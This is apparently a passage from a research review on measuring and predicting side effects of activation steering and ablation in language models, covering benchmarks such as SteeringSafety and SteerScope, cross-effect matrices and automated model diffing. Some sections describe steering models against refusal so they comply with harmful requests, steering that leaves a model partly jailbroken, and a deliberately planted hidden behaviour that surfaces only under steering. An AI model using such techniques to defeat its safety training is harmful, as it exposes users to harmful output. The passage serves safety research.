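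The close fit is weaker evidence for the explanation than it seems. Validity has separate parameters for positive and negative multipliers, so the preference formula has nine adjustable numbers, enough to fit many smooth curves. The fits also use only the multiplier, not the measured distance of an activation from its usual range. And utility counts only two answers, so a steered model that wrote an equally good review in other words would score badly.

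The analysis did lead to a training method that widens the gap between the two answers while keeping both likely. On a combined score from 0 to 2 for the concept, relevance and fluency, the method raised the best steering result from 1.56 to 1.65 in Gemma, but only from 1.64 to 1.65 in Qwen.

Steering in both directions helps separate overlap from this kind of disruption, because the effect of overlap should reverse with the direction of steering while the effect of disruption should stay the same. Suppose exam accuracy rises by 1 point at strength 50 and falls by 5 points at −50. Half the difference between the two changes, 3 points, estimates the effect of overlap at strength 50. Half their sum, −2 points, estimates the effect of disruption. The split is approximate because validity may fall faster in one direction than in the other.

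### Self-repair after an ablation

When a researcher ablates a component, later components receive a different input, and their changed outputs may restore part of the behaviour. Researchers call this self-repair. Suppose one head adds 3 to the logit of the right answer and a second head adds 0.5. After the researcher ablates the first, the second adds 2.5. The logit falls by 1 instead of 3, so the first head looks a third as important as it was. The circuit for the task with Mary and John contains backup heads like this, which contribute little until an ablation removes the heads that normally copy the name.

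Some compensation needs no backup component, because a transformer rescales its activations before each step. Suppose a component contributes a vector of length 60 to the residual stream and everything else contributes a vector of length 80 at right angles to it. The total has length 100. If the model rescales the total to length 1, everything else has length 0.8. After ablation, everything else has length 1 after rescaling, so every other contribution grows by 25%. This growth can restore part of the target behaviour, but can also alter behaviours unrelated to the ablated component. Steering usually has the opposite effect, because a long added vector shrinks everything else when the model rescales the total.

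Self-repair can hide a side effect as well as cause one. A control behaviour may survive an ablation only because a backup component takes over, which may not happen on other prompts. To measure self-repair, a researcher can repeat the ablation while holding the other components' outputs and the rescaling factor at their original values. In the first example, the logit would then fall by 3, and the difference of 2 from the ordinary result is due to self-repair.

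### Anthropic's study of 29 features

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early systematic test for side effects. It took 29 features related to social bias and politics from a sparse autoencoder trained on Claude 3 Sonnet and steered the model with each one at strengths from −20 to 20. Accuracy on general exam questions held up between −5 and 5 for all 29 features and fell sharply outside that range. Accuracy on medical research questions followed much the same pattern.

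Side effects appeared well within this workable range. Raising a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%, although the feature was not necessarily active on text about age. Steering with a feature for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percentage points, while steering with a feature for worries about immigrants taking jobs changed it by only 3.9 points. Anthropic had chosen the features by the text on which they were active, and concluded that this text does not reliably predict what steering with them will do.

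Some broad effects were beneficial. Two features related to neutrality and balance lowered bias scores in all nine categories, though one of them slightly reduced accuracy on the bias test. The measurements were noisy because the researchers estimated each probability from only ten sampled answers. They also steered the tokens of both the question and the answer, which may have changed how the model interpreted the question.

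Prompting also had side effects. The *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus, 2024) reports results for five prompts that gave the model different views on abortion. Depending on the prompt, the share of anti-abortion answers ranged from 12.8% to 83.0%, and the share of anti-immigration answers from 16.3% to 51.5%. The second range is half as wide as the first. For the anti-abortion feature, the shift on immigration was about 43% of the shift on abortion, though the extremes of five prompts are not strictly comparable with the two ends of a steering sweep. Some of the shift on immigration may be a reasonable inference, since people's views on the two subjects are often correlated.

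### SteeringSafety

Later sets of tests cover many more behaviours. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, combine 18 datasets into nine groups.

| Group | What the tests measure |
|---|---|
| Refusal | Whether the model complies with harmful requests |
| Implicit bias | Stereotyped answers to multiple-choice questions |
| Explicit bias | Agreement with toxic statements about groups of people |
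| Intrinsic hallucination | Answers that conflict with a supplied text or ignore its gaps |
| Extrinsic hallucination | Factual claims with no support |
| Social behaviours | Sycophancy, brand preference, claims to human traits, prolonging conversations |
| Reasoning | Simple questions, expert questions and long documents |
| Epistemic integrity | Common misconceptions, and altering a user's opinion while rewording it |
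| Normative judgement | Common-sense morality and political views |

They steered three models, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on each of the first five groups and measured the effect on all nine. For refusal, they tried to make the model comply with harmful requests, as an attacker would. They compared five methods. Three use the difference between average activations as a direction. DIM removes this direction, ACE replaces it with a reference value, and CAA adds it. PCA and LAT instead add the main direction along which the activations vary.

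For each intervention they calculated effectiveness and entanglement, their word for changes in behaviours outside the steered group. If $y_d$ is the score on dataset $d$ before steering and $y_d'$ the score after it, then

$$\text{effectiveness} = \underset{d\,\in\,\text{target}}{\text{mean}}\ \frac{y_d' - y_d}{1 - y_d} \qquad \text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\underset{d\,\in\,\text{other}}{\text{mean}}\ (y_d' - y_d)^2}$$

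Squaring stops rises and falls from cancelling out and gives large changes extra weight. Four changes of 0, 0, 0 and −0.20 give an entanglement of 0.10, twice the average absolute change. Improvements count the same as losses, so entanglement measures how much a model changed, not how much worse it became.

The table shows which behaviours moved together.

| Steering towards | Other behaviours that changed |
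|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | More sycophancy and more attempts to prolong the conversation; worse moral judgement in some models |
| Answers faithful to a supplied text | Political views and implicit bias in Gemma and Llama |
| Less bias | Hallucination rates in Gemma and Qwen; in Qwen, less implicit bias sometimes came with more explicit bias |

Social behaviours and normative judgement changed most, with entanglement above 10% in Llama and about 5% in the other two models. Reasoning changed by less than 2%, so a researcher who used only reasoning tests as controls would have missed most of the changes. The largest loss on a social behaviour was 76%, and steering against refusal lowered moral judgement by up to 26%.

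The direction of a side effect could differ between models and between steering methods. Steering for faithfulness to a supplied text made Gemma's answers more left-leaning and Llama's more right-leaning. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama to make fewer unsupported claims, PCA also made it more faithful to supplied texts, while CAA made it less faithful. They suggested superposition as a possible cause but did not test this.

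Two safeguards reduced the side effects. The standard procedure discarded any setting that shifted next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions by more than a KL divergence of 0.1. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled. Another procedure steered only when the prompt resembled those the intervention was meant for. This gave a better trade-off for refusal and hallucination but not for bias, because the bias test prompts looked too much like ordinary ones. Even then, steering Llama towards faithful answers left it partly jailbroken, more biased and less moral.

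Siu and colleagues also rank the methods by effectiveness divided by entanglement. This ratio can mislead because effectiveness is a share of the remaining room for improvement, while entanglement is an absolute change. Suppose an intervention raises the target score by 0.01 and has an entanglement of 0.01. If the target score started at 0.90, effectiveness is 0.01 / 0.10 = 0.10 and the ratio is 10. If it started at 0.05, the ratio is about 1. This may be why LAT has ratios above 7 for bias in Gemma and Qwen even though it has little absolute effect on bias.

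### SteerScope and the comparison with prompting

SteeringSafety compares steering methods with one another, but people can also try to change a model's behaviour by prompting it. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) include prompting in SteerScope, a set of tests from October 2026. They compared 19 forms of activation steering, two forms of prompting and two forms of fine-tuning in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each method was used to make responses express one of 500 concepts, and a language model scored each response 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it did so.

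SteerScope has 15 metrics. One measures this intended effect, one measures how well it carries over to other languages, and two measure how much a method depends on the amount and choice of training data. The remaining eleven measure side effects: relevance to the request, fluency, exam knowledge, truthfulness, two kinds of bias, language understanding, mathematics, adherence to exact instructions, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. The composite side effect at strength $m$ is the average loss across the eleven:

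$$\frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11}\frac{x_j(0) - x_j(m)}{s_j}$$

Here $x_j$ is the score on metric $j$, reversed where a lower score is better, and $s_j$ is the width of its scale. A fall in fluency from 1.9 to 1.5 on its 0-to-2 scale counts as 0.2. A composite of 0.10 means that the metrics fell by an average of 10% of the width of their scales.

Yang and colleagues plotted the composite against the concept score at each strength, producing a curve for each adjustable method. Prompting has no adjustable strength, so it appears as a single point. In general, the stronger the intended effect, the larger the side effects. Methods that trained the intervention on its results usually had better curves than those that only averaged activations or picked a feature from a sparse autoencoder.

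In both models, every steering method that had a stronger intended effect than the main prompting method also had larger side effects. For example, A-PSR, which learns to imitate a prompt's effect on the activations at every layer, raised the concept score more than prompting did. At its chosen strength, it raised that score by 1.20 in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger one, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. Steering was therefore still useful for reaching strong effects that the prompt did not produce.

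Some weak interventions raised the smaller model's accuracy on exam questions, which served as a control, and reversing them removed the gain or turned it into a loss. Overlap or a shared component would explain this pattern better than general disruption.

### Steering in other languages

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the results held when the requests were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish. They kept each method's strength fixed and compared the steered model with the unsteered one in the same language. The table gives some results for Gemma-2-2B, with the English figure first and the average for the other four languages second. Changes are on the scale from 0 to 2.

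| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 → 1.03 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 0.01 → 0.02 | 1.00 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 → 1.34 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.07 → 0.05 | 0.92 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 → 0.80 | 0.34 → 0.72 | 0.16 → 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.61 | 0.26 → 0.58 | 0.46 |
| FLAS | 1.06 → 0.47 | 0.67 → 0.57 | 0.15 → 0.28 | 0.43 |

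For most methods, the intended effect held while the side effects grew. Relevance fell more in the other languages for 11 of the 13 methods reported, and fluency fell more for 9. HyperSteer, which uses a second network to generate steering vectors from a description, reduced relevance twice as much in the other languages and fluency nearly three times as much. Someone who checked only whether the concept still appeared would have missed this and concluded that the method carried over perfectly.

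Retention is the improvement in an overall score in the new languages divided by the improvement in English. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the concept, relevance and fluency scores, $3/(1/C + 1/I + 1/F)$, which is zero if any of the three is zero. Difference in means and FLAS, which moves activations in several learned steps, have nearly the same retention. However, difference in means kept its intended effect and damaged the text more, while FLAS lost more than half of its intended effect. A report of retention therefore also needs to give the change in each of the three scores.

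### How far the SteerScope ranking holds

The comparison with prompting depends partly on how the composite combines the scores. Gains can offset losses, so an intervention that improved ten metrics by 0.01 and worsened the eleventh by 0.10 would have a composite of zero. Yang and colleagues tested part of this problem by recalculating the result with a million random sets of weights. When all weightings were equally likely, in more than 99.8% of cases for each model, no method beat prompting on both measures. When they favoured weightings that relied on only a few metrics, the figure fell to 89% in the smaller model and 92% in the larger. So a user who cares about only one or two behaviours may find a steering method that works better than prompting for them.

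Some metrics are also hard to interpret when the output is incoherent. Incoherent text is neither a harmful answer nor a refusal, so a badly damaged model can look safe. This may be why the ranking of methods by needless refusals correlated weakly, or even negatively, with the rankings by most other metrics. The relevance metric is hard to interpret for a different reason. The training examples and prompts required the concept even where it did not fit the request, so some loss of relevance is part of what the methods had to learn.

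Both models are from the same family, date from 2024 and are small by 2026 standards. The single-layer methods all used layer 20, which is about 77% of the way through the smaller model but 48% through the larger one. A difference between the two models could therefore come from the layer's relative depth as well as model size, and another layer might suit some methods better. Each method also used the same set of strengths for all 500 concepts, and a single strength for the language tests, though the best strength probably varies by concept. The results are good evidence that prompting is a strong baseline in these models, but weaker evidence about how well steering could work at its best.

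### Invented facts and repetition in summaries

Summarisation tasks reveal damage that fluency scores miss. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered 13 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, to change the topic, sentiment, toxicity or readability of their summaries of chats, news articles and scientific papers. They computed the steering vectors from differences between average activations and applied them at multipliers from −5 to 5.

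Quality fell substantially above a multiplier of about 2, in two stages. The models first invented facts that suited the steering. Steering towards positive sentiment sometimes added happy events that were not in the source, and steering towards negative sentiment added unhappy ones. At higher multipliers, the text collapsed into repeated words associated with the steering direction. A summary from the first stage can be fluent and free of repetition, so it could pass the coherence checks that researchers often use to set the highest usable multiplier. Only a comparison with the source would reveal the error. The evidence for the two stages comes from reading examples, so it does not show how often the models invented facts.

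Toxicity was the hardest property to induce, probably because safety training works against it. Toxic words appeared only at multipliers of about 2 or more, usually in incoherent text. Steering towards toxicity also made summaries more negative, but steering towards negative sentiment did not make them noticeably more toxic. The overlap between two directions is symmetric, so it cannot explain this difference by itself, and the way later layers process each change must matter too.

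Braun and colleagues also compared steering with prompting. In the smaller models, steering generally had the stronger effect. In Llama 1B, a prompt for optimism raised the average sentiment of news summaries from −0.08 to 0.27, while steering with a multiplier of 2 raised it to 0.79. In larger models, the two were about equally strong. Prompting barely reduced quality at any model size, which agrees with the SteerScope result. Larger models' summaries stayed coherent and faithful at multipliers that degraded those of smaller models, so SteerScope's results from two small models may overstate the side effects in larger ones.

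Steering needed a smaller multiplier when combined with a matching prompt. In Gemma 12B, moving average sentiment by 0.5 took a multiplier of about 1.5 with steering alone, but a multiplier of only 0.5 with the prompt added. The combination gave the best balance between control and quality at moderate strengths, but at high strengths it damaged the summaries more than steering alone did.

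## Predicting side effects before intervening

With the tests described so far, researchers find side effects only after steering the model, and they have to repeat the tests for every new direction. In August 2026, Ong and colleagues asked whether they could predict from the unsteered model which behaviours a direction would increase and which it would decrease. They first collected a large set of measured side effects to check such predictions against.

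### The cross-effect matrix

A cross-effect matrix has a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured behaviour. Each entry is the amount by which steering the row's behaviour changes the column's behaviour. Ong and colleagues built one matrix each for Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their list of 67 behaviours covers general assistance, coding, research, tutoring, customer support, creative writing and safety.

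They computed a difference-in-means direction for each behaviour from about 50 pairs of prompts and added it to every token at a middle layer. In the three models, 52, 52 and 47 of the directions reliably changed the behaviour they were computed for. They used the remaining behaviours only as columns.

A behaviour can change only on prompts that might elicit it, and a request for a short story is unlikely to elicit a refusal. Ong and colleagues therefore used six sets of 16 prompts, covering ambiguous requests, coding problems, questions about a document, messages from upset users, creative writing, and borderline harmful requests.

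They then found each direction's usable range, in which perplexity rose by at most 20% and the text had no heavy repetition. Within that range they tested five evenly spaced doses, negative and positive, and sampled four responses to each prompt at each dose. This came to about 128,000 responses per model. A larger model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every response on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

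For each prompt $p$, they fitted a straight line to the scores, with slope $\hat\beta_{ijp}$ for steered behaviour $i$ and measured behaviour $j$. The reported effect is the average slope over the 96 prompts, multiplied by the width $w_i$ of the dose range:

$$\Delta_{ij} = w_i \cdot \frac{1}{96}\sum_{p=1}^{96}\hat\beta_{ijp}$$

Suppose a thoroughness direction has a range from −0.02 to 0.02, in units of the residual stream's typical length. At five doses evenly spaced across that range, the average scores for disclosing uncertainty are 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4. The slope is 10 points per unit of dose and the range is 0.04 wide, so the effect is 0.4 points. The actual ranges differed greatly between models, with upper limits of 0.008 to 0.06 in Gemma-3-4B and 0.3 to 0.8 in Qwen, so effect sizes are comparable only within a model.

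### Many side effects, one main pattern

Steering one behaviour changed another in 33% of the tested pairs in Gemma-3-4B, 49% in Gemma-3-12B and 50% in Qwen, after correcting for the number of pairs (explained in the next section). On average, each steered behaviour had 22 to 33 side effects, depending on the model. The median side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. The largest in Gemma-3-4B was 1.09 points, when steering towards clear explanations of policy made the model show more initiative. Steering initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed only 9. Random directions moved the scores by about 0.007 points even at 7.5 times the usual dose, though this control was very small.

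One pattern accounted for about 64% of the variance in each matrix. At one end the model volunteers suggestions, gives examples and builds up explanations step by step, and at the other it writes short, punchy answers. Many side effects are therefore versions of the same change, towards either more elaborate or terser answers. The pattern remained dominant after Ong and colleagues removed the effect of length from the scores, so it is not just a result of the judge scoring long answers higher. In unsteered text, the main pattern explained only about 9–10% of the variance, which suggests that the 67 scores do not simply measure the same thing.

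A researcher could use this to check first whether a new direction makes answers more elaborate. That check would still miss a lot, because about half of the individual side effects lay mostly outside the main pattern, as did most of the effects on the core safety behaviours in the Gemma models.

### Effects that reverse when the roles are swapped

In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. This may be because a thorough answer includes caveats, but an answer filled with caveats has less room for other content. Among pairs in which each behaviour significantly affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18–26%. When Ong and colleagues split the prompts into random halves, at least 95% of these pairs kept both signs in both halves.

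A symmetric measure cannot predict when two directions affect each other with opposite signs. For example, the cosine between two directions is the same whichever comes first, so any rule based on it alone makes the same prediction for both effects. If the true effects are +0.4 and −0.3, a positive or negative prediction will have the wrong sign for one of them. The prediction with the smallest squared error is their average, 0.05, which is off by 0.35 in both cases.

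A symmetric rule could still get 87–91% of the signs right in these pairs, because it can be right about one effect in each reversed pair and both effects in every other pair. So asymmetry is probably not the only reason that cosine similarity did badly.

Directions made from average activations may also lack information about asymmetric relations, such as which of two concepts includes the other. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, tested this in mathematics, where such relations are exact. For example, every field is a ring, but not every ring is a field. In the models tested, the vectors reflected how closely two concepts were related but not which included the other. A probe on the same models' activations could detect whether an object was an instance of a structure, so the models represented an asymmetric relation that the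 vectors did not capture.

### How little cosine similarity predicted

Ong and colleagues fitted a line from cosine similarity to the measured effects, leaving out one behaviour at a time and testing the line on that behaviour. Ordinary cosine similarity explained 6% of the variance in Gemma-3-4B, 1% in Gemma-3-12B and 19% in Qwen. Whitened cosine, which corrects for steering directions that all point broadly the same way, did best in the Gemma models, and ordinary cosine did best in Qwen. The best variant for each model explained at most 23%. A researcher would have to measure the effects first to know which variant predicts them best.

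A low cosine similarity between a steering direction and the refusal direction was no evidence that steering was safe, though some researchers treat it as reassuring. For this check to work, the cosine should correlate positively with the measured effect on refusal. The correlations were −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11, and the uncertainty intervals excluded anything above 0.19.

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* found a much stronger relationship. In six models, the same kind of cosine explained most of the variation in how nine steering vectors affected compliance with harmful requests. The results may differ because that study chose a refusal direction for its ability to control refusal and used clearly harmful requests, while only one of Ong and colleagues' six prompt sets gave the model much reason to refuse. But removing the vectors' overlap with the refusal direction, which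 made the cosine zero, reduced their effect on safety by only about 15–25% in most models. A low cosine would therefore have been falsely reassuring in that study too.

Similarity may be more useful within a narrow family of behaviours. *Stories in Space* (2026) reports that the distance between two concepts in a model's representation correlated with the effect that steering one had on the other, at 0.65 for six emotions and 0.42 for six story themes. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) found that a speech model's directions for anger and surprise had a cosine of 0.60, nearly as high as the 0.65 between two anger directions built from different speakers. Steering failed to produce the emotions that had near-ties like this one. Both studies cover far fewer behaviours than the 67 in the matrix.

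### A forecast from unsteered text

Ong and colleagues' forecast separates causing a behaviour from detecting it. A researcher adds the steering direction $v_i$ to cause behaviour $i$, and a probe $r_j$ detects behaviour $j$ in the activations four or five layers later. Each probe is a linear regression from those activations to the judge's score, trained on 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary responses per model.

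A steering direction may look different by the time it reaches the later layer. They therefore trained a second regression, the propagation map $W$, to predict the later activations from those at the steering layer. It uses the same unsteered responses. The forecast effect is

$$\hat M_{ij} = (W v_i)\cdot r_j$$

In an invented two-dimensional example, the thoroughness direction is (1, 0) and the uncertainty direction is (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine is 0.6. The map turns them into (1, 0.5) and (0.6, 1.1). The thoroughness probe is (0.8, −0.6) and the uncertainty probe is (0.2, 0.6).

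- Steering thoroughness changes uncertainty by 1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.50.
- Steering uncertainty changes thoroughness by 0.6 × 0.8 − 1.1 × 0.6 = −0.18.

The forecast can reverse because each calculation uses a different direction and a different probe. It also covers behaviours that nobody has managed to steer, since it requires only a probe for the behaviour being measured.

To test the forecast, Ong and colleagues held out one steered behaviour at a time and compared its predicted side effects with the measured ones. The table gives the average rank correlations.

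| Method | What it requires | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Steering directions | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.282 |
| Whitened cosine | Directions and unsteered text | 0.244 | 0.274 | 0.248 |
| Probes without the map | Unsteered text | 0.288 | 0.338 | 0.248 |
| Probes with the map | Unsteered text | 0.354 | 0.393 | 0.352 |
| Probes on the real change in activations | Steering the model | 0.327 | 0.447 | 0.343 |
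| Each behaviour's average effect | A measured matrix | 0.262 | 0.191 | 0.150 |
| Side effects of the most similar direction | A measured matrix | 0.466 | 0.518 | 0.523 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | – | 0.827 | 0.890 | 0.907 |

The full forecast did better than every other method that requires no steering, but was still far below the limit. These figures cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes detected well in unsteered text. Over all 67 behaviours, the correlations fell to 0.221, 0.299 and 0.267, and a simpler method did slightly better than the full forecast in each Gemma model.

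The second-last method in the table finds the known direction with the highest cosine similarity to the new one and copies that direction's measured side effects. Its success shows that similar directions tend to have similar side effects on other behaviours, even though their similarity doesn't predict much about how they affect each other. A team that often steers the same model might therefore find it worthwhile to measure a matrix of side effects once.

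### Forecasting the sign and the size

Ong and colleagues flagged the 10% of effects that the forecast ranked largest and checked whether each behaviour rose or fell as predicted. The predicted direction was right for 68%, 78% and 71% of these effects in the three models. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right for 50–58%.

Cosine similarity was almost as accurate at predicting the sign of side effects. Its predictions were correct in 66%, 75% and 67% of the cases in its own top tenth. In a matched comparison, the forecast was one to four percentage points more accurate, but none of the three differences was distinguishable from zero. There is good evidence that the forecast ranks side effects better than cosine similarity does, but only weak evidence that it predicts their sign better. The forecast also covers more cases, since 19–28% of the flagged cases involved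 a behaviour with no reliable steering direction to compare.

The forecast also misses most of the large effects at this cutoff. It flagged only 18–23% of the largest tenth of measured effects, about twice as many as random flagging would catch. The predicted sign was right for 90–97% of those it caught. Flagging half of all effects caught 62–69% of the large ones, and the sign was right for 85–88% of those.

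The size of an effect depends more on which behaviour is measured than on which is steered. The measured behaviour explained 34–49% of the variance in size, and the steered behaviour explained 5–15%. Some behaviours move easily whatever a researcher steers, so ranking behaviours by how much they usually move found large effects better than the forecast did. Of the ranking's top five picks, 42–54% were among the largest tenth of effects, compared with 25–34% for the forecast. However, the ranking is computed from a matrix of measured effects, so it is not available for a new model.

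The forecast gives some idea of a direction's total side effects. The length of $W v_i$ correlated with the total at 0.51, 0.79 and 0.65. Part of this correlation comes from the dose, because directions that disrupt the text quickly had to be tested at lower strengths. With dose held constant, the correlations were 0.27, 0.60 and 0.56, and the first was no longer clearly different from zero.

Most of the forecast's error comes from the probes. Replacing the map's prediction with the real change in activations, which requires steering the model, hardly improved the results. Retraining the probes on measured side effects raised the correlation to between 0.65 and 0.70 for behaviours left out of training. So the later activations contain much of the information needed to predict side effects, but probes trained on ordinary text do not capture it. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*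 (2026) describes an extreme form of this problem in the outputs of attention heads, where some directions detect a concept well but suppress it when added. A probe along such a direction would predict the wrong sign for the effect.

### What a straight line and an average leave out

The doses in the matrix run from negative to positive, so a straight line captures only effects that reverse when the dose changes sign. If a behaviour scores 2.0, 2.5, 3.0, 2.5 and 2.0 at the five doses, the slope is zero, although the strongest dose in either direction lowers the score by a full point. General disruption tends to produce this shape, so the matrix may largely omit it. Ong and colleagues tested the significant effects for curvature and found it in 12–23% of the prompt-level fits, compared with the 5% expected by chance, though the curves were mostly slight. But a behaviour with a symmetric response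 would have no significant slope, so this test would have excluded it.

Averaging over the six prompt sets hides side effects that occur in only one of them. A change of 0.6 points on coding prompts alone appears as 0.1 in the average, about the smallest effect the experiment could detect. The data cannot show how common such cases are, because in Gemma-3-4B the differences between prompt sets correlated at only 0.28 when Ong and colleagues measured them on separate halves of the prompts.

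The scores are also uncertain. A second judge model from another company ranked the responses in nearly the same order (correlation 0.93), but both models could be making the same mistakes. One author rated responses for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, and agreement with the judge reached the preset standard of 0.70 on only four. Agreement was very high for empathy and the detection of harmful intent, but as low as 0.30 for other behaviours. These figures are rough because each behaviour had only 20 responses.

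### Behaviours missing from the list

The list of 67 behaviours mostly describes how an assistant answers. It has no entry for political views, social bias or switching into another language, which earlier studies found to be side effects of steering. It also contains many behaviours that involve saying more, such as initiative, thoroughness and giving examples. With a different list, the elaborate-to-terse pattern might explain less of the variance.

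Adding behaviours to the list would still miss side effects that nobody thought of. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, created side effects that few people would think to look for. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on documents about an invented character, Ducky, who explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. After training, the model showed neither behaviour in any test response. When they steered it towards the rubber-duck style, it discouraged friendships in up to 70% of its answers. The same steering had no such effect on a model that had not been trained on the documents.

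Overlap between the two directions did not explain the link, because the model still discouraged friendships in up to 60% of answers after Hahm and colleagues removed the overlap. That figure is the highest from a sweep over layers and doses, and the behaviour appeared in only part of the sweep.

A forecast like Ong and colleagues' would probably be unreliable here, although nobody seems to have tested this. The probe is trained on ordinary responses, so it can't learn to predict a behaviour that never appears in them. Hahm and colleagues planted these links deliberately, and they leave open whether ordinary training data create similar ones.

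### Whether the results carry over to other models

The broad findings held in all three models, but the behaviours with the most side effects differed between models, as did the best version of cosine similarity. In Qwen, unlike the Gemma models, the effects on core safety behaviours mostly followed the elaborate-to-terse pattern. A matrix from one model is therefore a poor guide to specific side effects in another.

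*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) reached a similar conclusion for single features. Duan steered 300 features in each of four models, from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-8B, and measured how consistent each effect was across contexts and how many later features it disturbed. Statistics collected before steering partly predicted both. In GPT-2 small, the best predictor was how crowded a feature's neighbourhood was, but for disturbance in Pythia it was the feature's direct effect on the output. Choosing features with favourable predictions gave more consistent effects in Pythia and less disturbance in Llama, but only GPT-2 small clearly improved on both. A researcher can repeat the procedure in a new model but has to fit the predictor again.

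The same probably applies to the propagation forecast. Training it on a new model takes only one or two thousand scored responses, but checking it requires steering the model. Ong and colleagues tested no model larger than 12 billion parameters, and other studies don't clearly show what happens with scale. Braun and colleagues found that larger models' summaries held up better under steering, while *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* found that steering had larger effects on safety under jailbreaks in the bigger Qwen models, up to 32 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues often found larger side effects in languages other than English, so forecasts checked only on English prompts could be too optimistic for people who use other languages.

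## Searching for unlisted side effects and judging a clean result

Fixed test sets and forecasts cover only the behaviours someone has listed. To find other side effects, researchers can collect responses from the original and altered models and search for any consistent differences. If they find none, they still have to work out how rare or small a side effect the search could have missed.

### Comparing outputs without a list

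Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, developed a search of this kind. It has four steps:

1. Sort prompts into groups on related subjects and have both models answer the same prompts.
2. For each group, give a language model 20 responses from each model and ask it to describe how they differ.
3. Give a second language model this description and one response to a new prompt from the same group, without revealing which model wrote it. The second model rates from 0 to 100 how well the response fits the original model rather than the altered one.
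4. Repeat the third step for 80 to 400 responses, half from each model, and test whether the ratings separate the two.

The new prompts are essential because any two sets of 20 responses will differ in some way by chance. Pope and colleagues measure the separation with the AUC, which is the chance that a random response from the original model gets a higher rating than a random response from the altered one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means the ratings separate the two sets perfectly.

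They first tested the search on differences they had created themselves. They instructed a Gemini model to answer as a person with one of 36 traits, such as an interest in art, and compared it with the uninstructed model on prompts about the other 35 traits. In each of four runs, at least one description identified the trait, and this held for all 36 traits. On average, 65% of the prompt groups led to a description that identified the trait, but the figure was only 10% for opposition to LGBTQ rights, which the model rarely expressed. This was a fairly easy test, since one correct description out of 35 counted as a success and an instruction to adopt a persona affects most answers.

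They then compared three models with altered versions. The table gives the number of descriptions that passed the test, averaged over three runs.

| Alteration | Questions about traits (135 groups) | Unfinished Wikipedia sentences (50) | Questions that invite misconceptions (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25 | 13 |
| Llama-3-8B, with ten facts edited in its weights | 41 | 37 | 13 |
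| Llama-2-7B, trained to forget Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 1 |

The edited model shows why an open search is useful. One of the ten edits made Tirana, the capital of Albania, the city where Abel Seyler was living when he died. Afterwards the model often drifted into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and it described entertainers as political figures. Hardly anyone would have listed this as a control behaviour. Scores on a standard test of traits, based on the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", changed by only about 0.015 on average. Pope and colleagues infer that the drift is linked to the Tirana edit because the two share a subject. Repeating the edits with cities in another region would test this inference.

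A description can pass even if part of it is false. Many descriptions combine several differences, and one obvious difference may be enough to separate the models. If a description mentions both a clinical tone and a greater willingness to deceive, the tone alone could produce a high AUC. A researcher who cares about the deception should test that claim separately.

### Rare differences and differences that never appear

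Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, had a judge model compare two responses to the same prompt instead of rating one at a time. They used 1,000 real user requests to propose differences between the models and another 500 to test them. For each proposed difference, the judge chose the response that showed it more strongly, or neither. They did not tell the judge which model wrote each response or which response they expected it to choose, and they randomised the order of the two responses.

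This gives each difference a frequency, the share of prompts on which the judge chose either response, and an accuracy, the share of those choices that matched the expected model. In a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the description "shorter responses" had a frequency of 83% and an accuracy of 94%. Harmful advice had a frequency of only 3.4% (17 of the 500 prompts), but the judge picked the expected model every time.

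A test that rates single responses would probably have missed the harmful advice. Suppose a side effect is obvious in a fraction $f$ of the altered model's responses and the rest look just like the original's. The AUC is then $0.5 + f/2$. With 400 ratings per description, Pope and colleagues needed an AUC of roughly 0.57 to 0.60, which corresponds to an effect in 14–20% of responses. An effect in 3.4% of responses would give an AUC of 0.517, and by their formula reliable detection would take about 20,000 ratings. The paired design needs far fewer because the judge can ignore the prompts on which nothing happened. A judge guessing on the other 17 would have had a 1 in 131,072 chance of getting them all right.

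Kempf and colleagues also examined a Gemma model that another team had trained to assume its user was a woman. Their method and a rival one based on sparse autoencoder features both missed this assumption, and found only that the model's answers had become shorter and worse. Kempf and colleagues then found that no response had stated the assumption and that few of the prompts gave the model an opportunity to state it. An open search doesn't need a list of behaviours, but its results still depend on the choice of prompts.

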